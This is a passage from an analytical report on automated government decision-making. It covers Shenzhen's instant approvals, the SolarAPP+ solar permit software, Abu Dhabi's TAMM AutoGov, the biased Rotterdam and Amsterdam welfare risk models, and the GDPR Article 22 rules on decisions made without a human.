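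The Chinese legal scholar Li Qing (2023) explains in *论自动化行政的正当性基础* ("On the legitimacy of automated administration") that the software gathers records from several departments, checks them against the conditions for approval and issues the document. Cities use such systems for permits, public services, simple certificates and ratings. Applicants no longer have to hand in papers that the government doesn't need.

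Fu Chuangyu's 2025 paper *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* (roughly, "When to permit fully automated administration in the age of AI") describes how a program checks an application to register a one-person business. The program compares the proposed name with a list of unacceptable ones, looks up the address in a shared database and confirms the owner's identity by face recognition. The owner picks the type of business from a fixed menu, so nobody has to interpret a description in the owner's own words.

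Some conditions are too vague for software to look up. For example, national rules forbid company names that offend public morals or harm the public interest, so officials wrote rules of interpretation and lists of banned words in advance. Shenzhen also lets "high-level talent" settle in the city. Software approves these applications instantly, but applicants first need a certificate recognising them as high-level talent, and officials decide who gets one. The claim that no human intervenes is therefore true only of the last step, after officials have made the difficult judgements.

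Other Chinese cities have set out which approvals they consider suitable for automation. Fu cites guidelines from Xi'an that favour simple matters, such as renewals and replacement documents, where the standards are clear, the data are machine-readable and nobody needs to visit a site.

### When the software does not approve

Official accounts of Shenzhen's system focus on successful applications. The name check blocks banned words, and the owner can presumably try another name. But if the form won't accept an application, the applicant has in effect been refused, possibly without a letter to object to.

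Software can also refuse an application outright. Fu discusses a court case from Xi'an in which a system rejected a company's new name under a rule against misleading the public. Even applicants who have agreed to an automated decision may dispute how the program tests a name, so Fu wants the authorities to explain the method beforehand. If someone objects, they can transfer the case to an official.

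Shenzhen offers this kind of help for vehicle services. Shenzhen Daily's *Buying a car in Shenzhen?* (2026) reports that 41 common services are available online, that people complete about 60 per cent of transactions digitally, and that the city has opened special counters for complex or unsuccessful applications. These counters are more useful if the officials there can change a result as well as explain it.

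Li argues that the applicant's consent is enough to justify replacing an official with software that grants a benefit, because the applicant is trading personal data for less paperwork. Software that takes something away without an official would need authorisation from the same kind of law that created the power to do so. The distinction is sensible, but it classifies a system by its successful applications. A program that approves most applicants still leaves some without a licence, and an applicant can't consent on behalf of a neighbour affected by the result.

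Fu is more doubtful about consent. He gives the example of a driver who settled a traffic offence at a self-service machine because the queue at the counter was long, and later challenged the fine. If the human route is much slower, choosing the machine may be weak evidence that someone accepts an automated decision.

In another of Fu's cases, a police database automatically marked a car as due for scrapping, and Shenzhen's vehicle office declared its number plates void without notifying the owner. A Shenzhen court treated the missing notice as a minor procedural fault and let the decision stand. Someone who has applied for a licence will notice if it doesn't arrive, but this owner hadn't applied for anything and had no reason to check the register.

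### Solar permits in American cities

In most of the United States, a homeowner who wants rooftop solar panels needs a permit from the local building department. An official traditionally checks the plans against the building and electrical codes. The review takes only 25 to 60 minutes, but applicants often wait a week or more for it to start.

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a federal research institution, developed SolarAPP+ to remove that wait. It worked with local governments, solar companies and the organisations that write the codes, and launched the software in July 2021 after a pilot in five communities. Cities and counties can use it for free.

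A contractor enters the equipment and wiring for a project into SolarAPP+. According to SolarAPP Foundation's *Technical FAQ*, the software calculates values such as the necessary wire size and looks up panels, inverters and batteries in California's database of approved equipment. The system is rule-based and, according to an NREL leaflet, immediately returns errors to the contractor for correction. If the design passes, the contractor gets a permit at once, either from SolarAPP+ or from the city's own software after uploading the approved design.

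The software relies on the contractor to state the total area of the roof and to promise not to build on an unpermitted structure. There is no traditional site plan, so the software can't compare these statements with a drawing.

SolarAPP+ also leaves out many projects. It excludes panels on the ground, on commercial buildings and on blocks of flats, according to the SolarAPP Foundation's *What types of systems are eligible for SolarAPP+ review?* In Sacramento, only licensed contractors may use it, according to the City of Sacramento's *Residential Solar*, so homeowners who want to do the work themselves cannot. An official handles excluded projects in the ordinary way.

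### How much time the software saved

NREL evaluated its own software. Its *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis* reports that the five pilot communities spent 383 hours setting up the software and saved only 236 hours of review during the pilot. The savings grew as more contractors used it.

The most detailed results come from *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 47 cities and counties for records and got usable data from 32. They compared SolarAPP+ permits with permits the same places had issued through their ordinary process. Contractors chose which route to take, and the researchers did not adjust for differences between the two groups.

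The median wait for an ordinary permit was seven business days, and 13 per cent took more than 30. With SolarAPP+ the median was zero, and fewer than 1 per cent took more than 30 days. The median time from application to passed inspection was 33 business days with SolarAPP+ and 47.5 without it. For projects with a battery, it was 29 days with SolarAPP+ and 52 without.

The faster permit can explain only about half of the 14.5 days, since ordinary review took a median of seven. Some of the rest may be time spent revising plans, which the seven-day figure leaves out. Contractors who chose SolarAPP+ may also have been quicker at the rest of the project. Cook and colleagues mention this possibility and call their results approximate. The software clearly shortened the wait for a permit, but its effect on the length of the whole project is less certain.

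*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026), published by NREL under its new name, the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), found a smaller difference of 12 business days. Contractors submitted 37,393 permits through SolarAPP+ in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023. SolarAPP+ permits made up about 43 per cent of all solar permits in the participating places in both years, although the software's designers had aimed for 70 to 80 per cent of rooftop projects.

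SolarAPP+ moved from NREL to the SolarAPP Foundation, a non-profit organisation, in December 2024, according to *Final Technical Report* (Dalecki, Cook and colleagues, 2025). In an article reposted by Energy Jobline, the foundation's head puts SolarAPP+'s total at over 100,000 permits in more than 300 jurisdictions across 17 states.

State laws have driven much of this growth. The City of Fullerton explains that a 2022 law requires most California cities and counties to issue these permits automatically or in real time. According to the Maryland Energy Administration's *Maryland SolarAPP+ Implementation Grant Program* (2026), local authorities in Maryland must automate the permits by August 2027.

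SolarAPP Foundation's *About SolarAPP+* lists board members from two Californian cities and the International Code Council, which writes model building codes. Others come from Tesla and Sunrun, which sell solar systems, so companies that want quick approvals help govern the software that checks designs like theirs. Their expertise is useful, but their interest in quick approvals is a good reason for someone independent to test whether the software approves unsafe designs.

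### The inspector on the roof

After the contractor installs the panels, an inspector visits the house to compare the equipment with a SolarAPP+ checklist, look for signs of a weak roof and check that firefighters would have room to move around the panels. A project built on an unpermitted structure fails and can't go ahead until someone fixes the problem.

On the ordinary route, an official reviews the plans and an inspector later checks the installation. SolarAPP+ removes the first check, so the inspector has to catch any problem an official might have noticed in the plans.

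If the software were approving many bad designs, SolarAPP+ projects should fail inspection more often than ordinary ones, but the evidence is mixed. In NREL's data from seven places in 2021, SolarAPP+ projects failed 17 per cent of inspections and ordinary projects 27 per cent. In 2022, according to NREL, SolarAPP+ projects failed 29 per cent less often. But in 2023, Cook and colleagues found that 35 per cent of SolarAPP+ projects without batteries failed at least one inspection, compared with 29 per cent of ordinary ones.

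Phoenix largely accounts for the reversal. In the other ten places, the failure rates were 23 per cent for SolarAPP+ projects and 26 per cent for ordinary ones. Phoenix apparently had above-average failure rates on both routes, perhaps because its inspectors were stricter or its contractors worse. These figures do not show whether automated approval makes installations more or less safe.

Where the reason was known, 78 per cent of failures among SolarAPP+ projects involved poor workmanship. No official could have seen that in the plans, because the contractor hadn't done the work yet. About 17 per cent involved a missing checklist or an installation that didn't match the approved design. If a city can afford only one human check, these figures are a reason to inspect the finished work rather than review the plans.

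But inspection results can't reveal mistakes that the inspector also missed. If SolarAPP+ calculates the wrong wire size, the inspector may find that wire on the roof and approve it because it matches the checklist. Occasional inspections without the checklist would show how often this happens.

Virtual inspections, in which an inspector typically watches a video or looks at photos, may also replace some site visits. The SolarAPP Foundation now employs a head of product for them. They could save inspectors a lot of driving, but as with the Dutch camera cars, inspectors would see only what the camera showed.

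### What Abu Dhabi has automated

The government of Abu Dhabi, the emirate around the city of the same name, offers more than 1,100 public and private services through an app called TAMM. In October 2025 it launched TAMM AutoGov, which it calls the world's first AI public servant. *With TAMM AutoGov, government services 'just happen' in the background of daily life* (Ghaith, 2025) reports that AutoGov manages licence renewals, bill payments and healthcare appointments in the background. Users can set preferences for what it does (Virgin Radio Dubai, 2025).

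Only some of this involves administrative decisions. Renewing a licence does, because it determines someone's rights, unlike paying a bill or booking a doctor's appointment. An automatic renewal may be unwelcome, for example if a shopkeeper who is about to close pays for another year because the software renewed the licence before they had decided.

Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which runs TAMM, reported that in 2025 it resolved 90 per cent of requests within a day. Arabian Business reports that 95 per cent of requests were resolved "through AI" and that more than 1.9 million cases were completed by chat. But a request could be a question about opening hours, and resolving it through AI could mean that software helped an official. The figures don't show how many licences the software granted alone, how many it refused or how often it was wrong.

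Some of the automation happens outside the app. The Abu Dhabi Media Office reports more than 100 uses of AI in more than 40 government bodies, and describes software that detects events in residents' lives and starts the relevant services even if they haven't applied. This could help people who don't know what they are entitled to, but anyone the software misses may never learn that there was a decision to question.

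Other features were still plans when the government presented them in October 2025. Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi unveils world’s first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025* (2025) described dashboards that would remind residents of deadlines and pods that would soon connect them to a human agent by hologram. The Department of Government Enablement also promised to roll out a tool by mid-2026 that would let every government employee build AI applications without programming. If employees use it to automate decisions, thousands of people will be able to turn rules into software, rather than a few designers.

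The Department of Government Enablement explains that TAMM users can already talk to a human agent by video or phone. These agents help users who ask, which is different from having an official check a decision.

The national government of the United Arab Emirates uses AI for more than approvals. The National (2026) reported in May that the government already uses AI agents in tax auditing, technical support and procurement, and wants AI to provide half of its services within two years. A tax audit can end with a bill, so the ease of automating licence renewals is a poor argument for automating audits.

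### Why approvals need less checking than refusals

Automation looks least troubling when the applicant gets what they asked for, a clear rule determines the decision, the city can reverse a mistake and someone inspects the result afterwards. A standard rooftop solar permit comes close to meeting all four conditions. A welfare refusal gets no such inspection, and a mistaken one can leave the applicant unable to pay the rent while they wait for a correction.

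A city can use this difference by letting software approve applications but never refuse them. Suppose it gets 1,000 applications, and an official needs 40 minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take about 667 hours. If software approves 700 and officials review the other 300, the work drops to 200 hours, and an official still considers every application that is refused. Nora's application for a heating allowance would have been among the 300.

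Reviewing decisions only when someone objects can catch wrong refusals, but it finds almost none of the wrong approvals because the people who receive them usually keep quiet. The city has to look for those itself by inspecting results or checking a random sample.

Software that can only approve applications can also harm people when there isn't enough for everyone. In Gothenburg, each child who got a place at a full school kept another child out. Shenzhen limits the number of new cars and distributes the right to register one partly by lottery, so wrongly approving one applicant can keep another from registering a car.

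### A wrong approval next door

Suppose Dana, who lives in an American terraced house, hires a contractor to put 40 square metres of solar panels on her 100-square-metre roof. The fire rules in this example require wider gaps around panels that cover more than a third of a roof. Dana's cover 40 per cent, but the contractor enters the roof area as 130 square metres, which lowers the figure to 31 per cent. SolarAPP+ approves the design and gives the inspector instructions to check for the narrower gaps.

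The inspector measures the gaps, finds that they match the instructions and passes the project. Two years later a fire breaks out, firefighters can't get past the panels quickly enough, and it spreads to Luis's house next door. Luis never applied for anything or got a letter. The approval was favourable to Dana, the rule was clear and an inspector came, but the inspection relied on the same wrong number as the permit.

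An official reading the plans might have noticed the mistake, or might have trusted the contractor's drawing. The surest remedy is for the inspector to measure the roof. More generally, a later inspection protects neighbours only if the inspector checks the information that the software accepted without verification.

The timing of inspections also matters. An American solar system normally has to pass inspection before the owner may switch it on. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, gives some businesses permits in an average of 8.5 minutes if they sign a promise to follow the rules, and checks them within two months, according to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai's Pudong cuts business licensing time from weeks to minutes*. The scheme includes food businesses, so a café could serve customers for weeks before an inspector sees its kitchen. The city can withdraw the permit, but customers may already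 have food poisoning by then.

Pudong reduces this risk by excluding businesses with serious credit violations. American contractors can lose their licences if they lie. Quick approval seems to depend on having someone to hold responsible, which makes it harder to extend to people with no track record.

Withdrawing a wrong approval can do harm too. The café owner may have signed a lease and hired staff, just as a family in Trelleborg may already have spent a fast but mistaken payment on rent. Even if the approval was easy to grant, withdrawing it takes something away, so an official should review the withdrawal before it takes effect.

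### An applicant who does not fit the form

People who want to put solar panels in the garden, or install them without a contractor, can't use SolarAPP+, so an official reviews their plans as before. This is much better than an automatic refusal, provided the city keeps enough staff to review these applications. NREL expects automation to free officials for complicated projects, but a city could instead employ fewer officials.

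Suppose someone in Shenzhen wants to register a bakery under a family name that contains a banned word. Retyping the name won't help. The owner needs an official who can see that the name is harmless and has the authority to approve it, and the city needs to show on the screen how to reach that official.

Keeping both routes open costs money. Fu accepts that a law could make the automated route compulsory where the effect on people is small and the gain in efficiency is large. This would most likely hurt people with unusual cases, who are few and easy to overlook in an average. A city could protect them by publishing the waiting times for its human route. Cook and colleagues compared the two routes in 2023 but did not measure whether the wait for an official had changed since the software took over the simple cases.

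## Amsterdam and Rotterdam: how human review differs from fair data, digital literacy and open data

In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, officials investigated people before the city cut or refused their welfare benefits. But both cities had to stop using software that helped choose whom to investigate, because it treated some groups worse than others. Human review was already in place, so the fault lay in the data and the models. A city can also fail residents who struggle to use its website, or keep its records secret. These problems often occur alongside missing human review, but each has its own remedy.

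### Rotterdam's risk score

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to give each of them a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score, treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated about 1,000 people a year on average. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent almost two years obtaining the model and then tested it.

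The model used 315 facts about each person, including sex, age, neighbourhood and command of Dutch. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), reprinted from WIRED magazine, shows how these facts combined to change a person's position on the risk list. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam was at place 16,815 out of 30,000, and everyone above 27,000 risked an investigation. Changing his sex to female added 4,542 places, having two children 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The resulting single mother had done nothing suspicious but was at about place 28,700, well above the threshold.

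Lighthouse also tested the effect of language by making two copies of the city's data, one in which everyone spoke good Dutch and one in which everyone spoke it poorly. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people in the second copy. The model had no field for ethnicity, but poor Dutch can act as a proxy for it.

The city had trained the model on 12,707 earlier investigations. Only 52 of these concerned people under 27, although about 880 would have matched their share of recipients. Being young nevertheless raised the score more than any other trait. Some investigations had begun with random checks, but others followed anonymous tips or campaigns against a particular group, so the data partly reflected whom people had suspected before. The data also didn't distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes on a form.

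Lighthouse couldn't establish whether the groups with high scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the results of the investigations. Unequal scores alone don't prove that a model is wrong, but Rotterdam's own evaluation found its model only 50 per cent more accurate than picking people at random. If that refers to violations found per investigation, 100 random checks would find about 21. The model's 100 checks would find about 32, and the other 68 people would be investigated without any violation being found.

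According to Rotterdam City Council, these investigations were also a chance to review recipients' situations with them and see whether they needed support. Some were much less friendly. Investigators searched one mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

The score never stopped a payment by itself, so it was not an automated decision in the sense used here. Adding human review would not have helped this mother, because the home visit already provided it.

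### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried hard to avoid such problems. A caseworker there screens every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to an investigations department. More than half of those investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that fewer people would be investigated and more investigations would find a real problem. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

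The designers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of machine-learning model that makes it fairly easy to see how each feature affects the score. They limited it to 15 features, such as previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out sex, age and nationality, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity.

The training data came from 3,400 earlier investigations. In its technical analysis, Lighthouse Reports identifies two weaknesses in this data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The label also depended on officials' judgement, so the model could pick up their habits.

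The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30 per cent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model did not remove its influence. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

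To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application. In the next test, the retrained model wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate.

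### Fair by which measure?

The city's test used one of many definitions of fairness. Lighthouse's figures for the model before reweighting show how much the result depends on the definition chosen. The figures come from data in which roughly half the applications deserved an investigation, so the rates are far higher than they would be among ordinary applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
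| Share of applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 40% | 33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency.

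These two aims can conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 20 faulty applications in the first and 10 in the second, and a model finds all the faulty ones but wrongly flags 10 people in each group. The burden is equal, but the false discovery rate is 10 out of 30 in the first group (33 per cent) and 10 out of 20 in the second (50 per cent). If the city cuts the wrong flags in the second group to 5, both rates are 33 per cent, but people in the first group now bear twice the burden. Unless the model makes no wrong flags, both measures can be equal across the groups only if it finds the same number of faulty applications in each, which means missing at least half of those in the first.

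Reweighting had side effects of this kind in Amsterdam. Lighthouse found that it widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and that full-time parents did even worse relative to other applicants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could treat migrants as a group fairly and still discriminate against migrant women.

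### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other people.

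Lighthouse thinks the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the score at which the model flagged someone. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since there were so few applications, but the project's manager admitted the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, cancelled Smart Check. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

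The plan included human review throughout. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check, one official checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened the same applications independently during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's reprint states they did, while Lighthouse's analysis states that the model had fully replaced that screening.

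When the city cancelled the model, caseworkers took over the screening again, although the city's own test had found them biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold officials. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but postponed it several times.

Cancelling the model was reasonable regardless of its bias, because it led to more investigations without finding problems more reliably. But Chen's question still applies to the caseworkers. Having a person do the screening doesn't make it fair, so a city that tests software for bias should test its staff in the same way.

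### Three other concerns

Fair data practices require a city to collect and use personal data lawfully and to base its decisions on data that represent the people affected. The usual remedies are to delete data the city has no right to use, add data on missing groups, remove proxies and compare errors between groups. Rotterdam failed on representation when it let age dominate a model trained on data from only 52 young people.

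Digital literacy is residents' ability to use digital services, for example to fill in an online form or notice a fine in a digital government mailbox. Cities usually respond to low digital literacy with courses, simpler websites and help desks. They can also keep a paper option so that residents need the skill less.

Open data, in the broad sense used here, means that a city publishes its records and explains its algorithms. It may release datasets or source code, or list its algorithms in a register like the Dutch one. This lets outsiders look for mistakes but doesn't oblige anyone to correct them.

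Human review, by contrast, is about whether someone can change the result in a single case.

### What city charters promise

Amsterdam, Barcelona and New York founded the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights in November 2018, according to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities. The coalition's *Our Principles & Declaration* sets out five principles, covering internet access and digital literacy, privacy and data protection, transparent and non-discriminatory algorithms, participation, and open digital standards.

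The declaration therefore covers fair data, digital literacy and open data, but not human review. The closest promise is that everyone should be able to "question and change unfair, biased or discriminatory systems". Changing a system is a political process that can take years, and it is little help to someone who accepts the system and wants the city to reconsider one decision.

The Global Observatory of Urban AI's more practical *Self assessment guide for city procurement and development of Urban AI systems* also has no separate standard for human review. Its questions for officials are based on six ethical standards: non-discrimination, transparency, security, privacy, sustainability and accountability. Accountability does, however, include a right to an explanation.

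The March 2025 draft of UN-Habitat's *International Guidelines on People-Centred Smart Cities* makes digital literacy one of eight "pillars". The version that UN-Habitat (2025) then put to its member states calls for people to control their personal data, and for "the systematic use of human oversight" and ways to obtain redress. It also lists human oversight, along with fairness, transparency and accountability, as a requirement for AI systems.

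The guidelines don't specify whether an overseer has to look at individual cases. A manager who reads a monthly report on error rates oversees a system without reviewing any decision. A city could therefore claim to follow the principle even if nobody had opened any refused applicant's file.

UN-Habitat wrote the guidelines as a voluntary framework, so states would not have to follow them. Even so, UN-Habitat's *Proceedings of the United Nations Habitat Assembly* (2025) records that the committee preparing the May 2025 meeting failed to reach consensus on them, and that the assembly arranged further informal talks.

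### A city that gets everything else right

Suppose the city that refused Nora's heating allowance has solved the other three problems. Its registers are accurate, and it has checked that the program treats every group equally. Nora is good with computers, and the code is public. Before she applies, she finds the line that compares last month's income with the limit of €1,500. She can predict that her late wages will bring her income to €1,512 and that the program will refuse her.

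Nora now fully understands why she was refused the allowance, but she still doesn't receive it. The program doesn't account for the fact that her wages were paid late, and nobody has the job of considering it. She needs an official who can look at the payslip and count the €40 in the month when she earned it.

The city could improve the rule instead. If it used a three-month average, Nora would qualify. But suppose Omar earned €2,400 a month for two months, then lost his job and earned nothing in the third. His average is €1,600, so he wouldn't qualify under the new rule, even though he now has no income and would have qualified under the old one. The city could add an exception for people who lose their jobs, and then another for the next problem. Better rules reduce the number of cases that need human review, but the people who write them can't foresee every case.

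An official could help Nora or Omar only with the discretion to depart from the program's answer.

### A careful reviewer with biased data

The reverse case is a city with excellent reviewers and a biased model. Suppose the city has two groups of 1,000 welfare recipients, and 20 per cent of each group have broken a rule. The model selects 150 people from the first group and 50 from the second, but within each group it is no better than chance at finding those who have broken a rule. The reviewers have plenty of time, listen to everyone and never make a mistake.

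| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People selected | 150 | 50 |
| Violations found | 30 | 10 |
| People investigated for nothing | 120 | 40 |

Every decision is correct, but three times as many people in the first group lose money, and three times as many go through a pointless investigation. Someone who looked only at the number of violations found might conclude that the first group cheats three times as much. Reviewers can't see the unfairness in any single file because it comes from which files they receive.

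A reviewer can correct some bad data, such as a wrong income in a register, by phoning the person or asking for a payslip. Correcting a biased selection requires comparing groups and changing how people are chosen. A lottery would spread investigations evenly, but it might find fewer violations. On the rough figures for Rotterdam, 1,000 random investigations would find about 210 violations instead of 315. The city would have to decide whether finding the extra 105 violations justified singling out young people, parents and people with poor Dutch.

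Good data don't guarantee a good rule either, as Gothenburg's straight-line distances showed.

### What fairness measures leave out

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that measuring an algorithm's fairness misses most of the harm that automated decisions do. His example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan argues that even if they had found no difference, it would still be debatable whether a court may detain someone for a crime they might commit later. Comparing error rates between groups doesn't show whether the state treats any defendant justly.

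Narayanan gives three reasons why correcting for discrimination often isn't enough. The institution itself may be broken, so its software reproduces the fault. People may get no explanation and have no way to appeal. Or the dispute may be political, for instance about how far an organisation should make up for past injustice. He thinks appeals are harder to obtain than better statistics because they need staff, and paying staff reduces the savings from automation. Like Lipsky, he defends the discretion of officials who deal with the public.

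The objections to Smart Check partly support him. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop age and other variables from the model. The council still asked the city to end the experiment in March 2022. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, an objection that perfectly equal error rates would not have answered.

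But the same measures also gave Amsterdam a reason to stop. Narayanan accepts that they can be a useful warning, as long as nobody treats them as proof of justice. He bases his claim about most harms on his reading of well-known cases rather than a count of harms. Rotterdam's model did have a discrimination problem, since the city's own tests showed that it singled out some groups. Those tests were more useful than the city's response, which was to change the variables four times before giving up in 2021.

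Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place. This would suit Rotterdam, which attributes many violations to a law that makes people report small changes in their finances or household immediately, through a process many of them don't understand. A clearer process would prevent some of these violations without scoring anyone.

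### What a register tells one resident

New York is one of the few American cities that publish a list of the algorithms their agencies use. Local Law 35, passed in 2022, requires each agency to disclose every year the machine-learning and predictive tools it uses in decisions about the public, including tools that only assist staff. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) reports that the list grew from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022 to 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025.

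Some of the increase may come from agencies getting better at reporting. The total also combines tools that decide with tools that only help officials, so it isn't a count of automated decisions. Rule-based systems, which make most fully automated city decisions, seem to fall outside the law as Vital City describes it.

A resident who reads Amsterdam's fairly detailed entry for Smart Check can learn what kinds of data the model used, which officials checked its flags and which risk assessments the city carried out. They can't learn from it whether the model flagged their application, what score it gave or whether it had the right figure for their savings.

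An entry can also be misleading. Amsterdam last changed its Smart Check entry in September 2025, almost two years after the cancellation. It correctly listed the system as out of use, but still claimed that the model judged applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally. It did not mention that the pilot had shown otherwise.

Registers are more useful to people who can investigate a whole system, such as journalists, councillors and auditors, and they also help the city itself. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology"), a 2021 report by the city's audit office, found that Rotterdam had no complete overview of its algorithms and therefore didn't know what it needed to do about their risks. A register helps only if cities fill it in, and many Dutch cities had not entered their parking camera cars.

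### Where the concerns meet

A city that reviews decisions only when someone objects depends on its residents' skills. A resident who never opens the digital mailbox, or can't understand the letter, won't object in time. Such a city needs help desks and paper letters more than a city whose officials check each case beforehand.

Review also depends on records, because an official can't tell whether a program used the wrong figure unless the city has kept that figure. Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that recipients had no good way to see how the algorithm had contributed to their selection. They therefore couldn't point out that a high score was based on a mistake.

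Openness can conflict with fair data practices because the records that outsiders most need often describe real people. Rotterdam refused to give Lighthouse its training data, then accidentally included the data, without names, in a file of charts. Amsterdam ran the tests on its own computers and sent the journalists only the totals. This was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures, but it kept applicants' records private.

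Human review can be a source of bad data. In Rotterdam, 54 of the model's 315 variables came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. One was a field for general comments, coded as 1 if it contained any remark and 0 if it was blank. A note that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect on the risk score as a note that they showed none. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their notes, so a caseworker could unknowingly raise someone's risk score with a positive comment.

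## Laws that require, permit or limit decisions without a human

In the European Union, a city may not leave an important decision about a person entirely to software unless an exception applies. The United Kingdom dropped most of that ban in 2025 but kept the safeguards. American constitutional law often entitles people to a hearing, but it has no rule about software.

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. Marta rents a flat with her two children and applies to her city for housing benefit, which is for households with an income below €2,000 a month. She earns €1,400. Her former partner moved out in May, but the population register still lists him at her address. So the city's program adds his €2,100, calculates a household income of €3,500 and refuses her application without any official having seen it.

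### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law and binds public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 (reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators and the EU's Court of Justice treat this right as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

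Marta's refusal meets both conditions. Software alone made the decision, and the decision determined whether she gets money that the law provides for. The European regulators gave the denial of housing benefit as an example of a legal effect in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22.

The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The contract exception doesn't cover housing benefit, because the benefit isn't a contract. Consent is a weak basis too, because someone who needs help with the rent can't freely refuse the city's terms. In practice, the city needs a law that authorises the automated decision.

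National legislatures have used this exception differently. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets public bodies automate any decision needed to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, unless it involves profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Sweden changed its municipal law in 2022 so committees could delegate decisions to software. Germany and France set stricter conditions.

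For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees at least the right to have a human step in, to give one's view and to contest the result. It lists no such minimum rights for decisions that a law authorises. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, states only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention. The Court of Justice has since gone further in a case about credit scores.

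### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the woman would lack protection, because the lender would have to explain the decision without having the information to do so, while the agency that had the information would have no duty to provide it. The Court also said that a law authorising automated decisions must contain safeguards, including human intervention.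 A law that lets a city refuse Marta automatically should therefore also let her put her case to a person afterwards.

The ruling probably matters for cities that use risk scores, although it concerned a private loan. Rotterdam's score largely determined whom officials investigated, though it didn't stop anyone's benefits. If a home visit affects someone as significantly as a refused loan, the choice of whom to visit may be an automated decision. The court didn't decide that question, and a city could argue that an investigation only gathers facts.

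People also have a right to know how such a decision was made. *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR* (2022) describes the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" as one of the law's protections against automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this right means in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had found her a poor credit risk.

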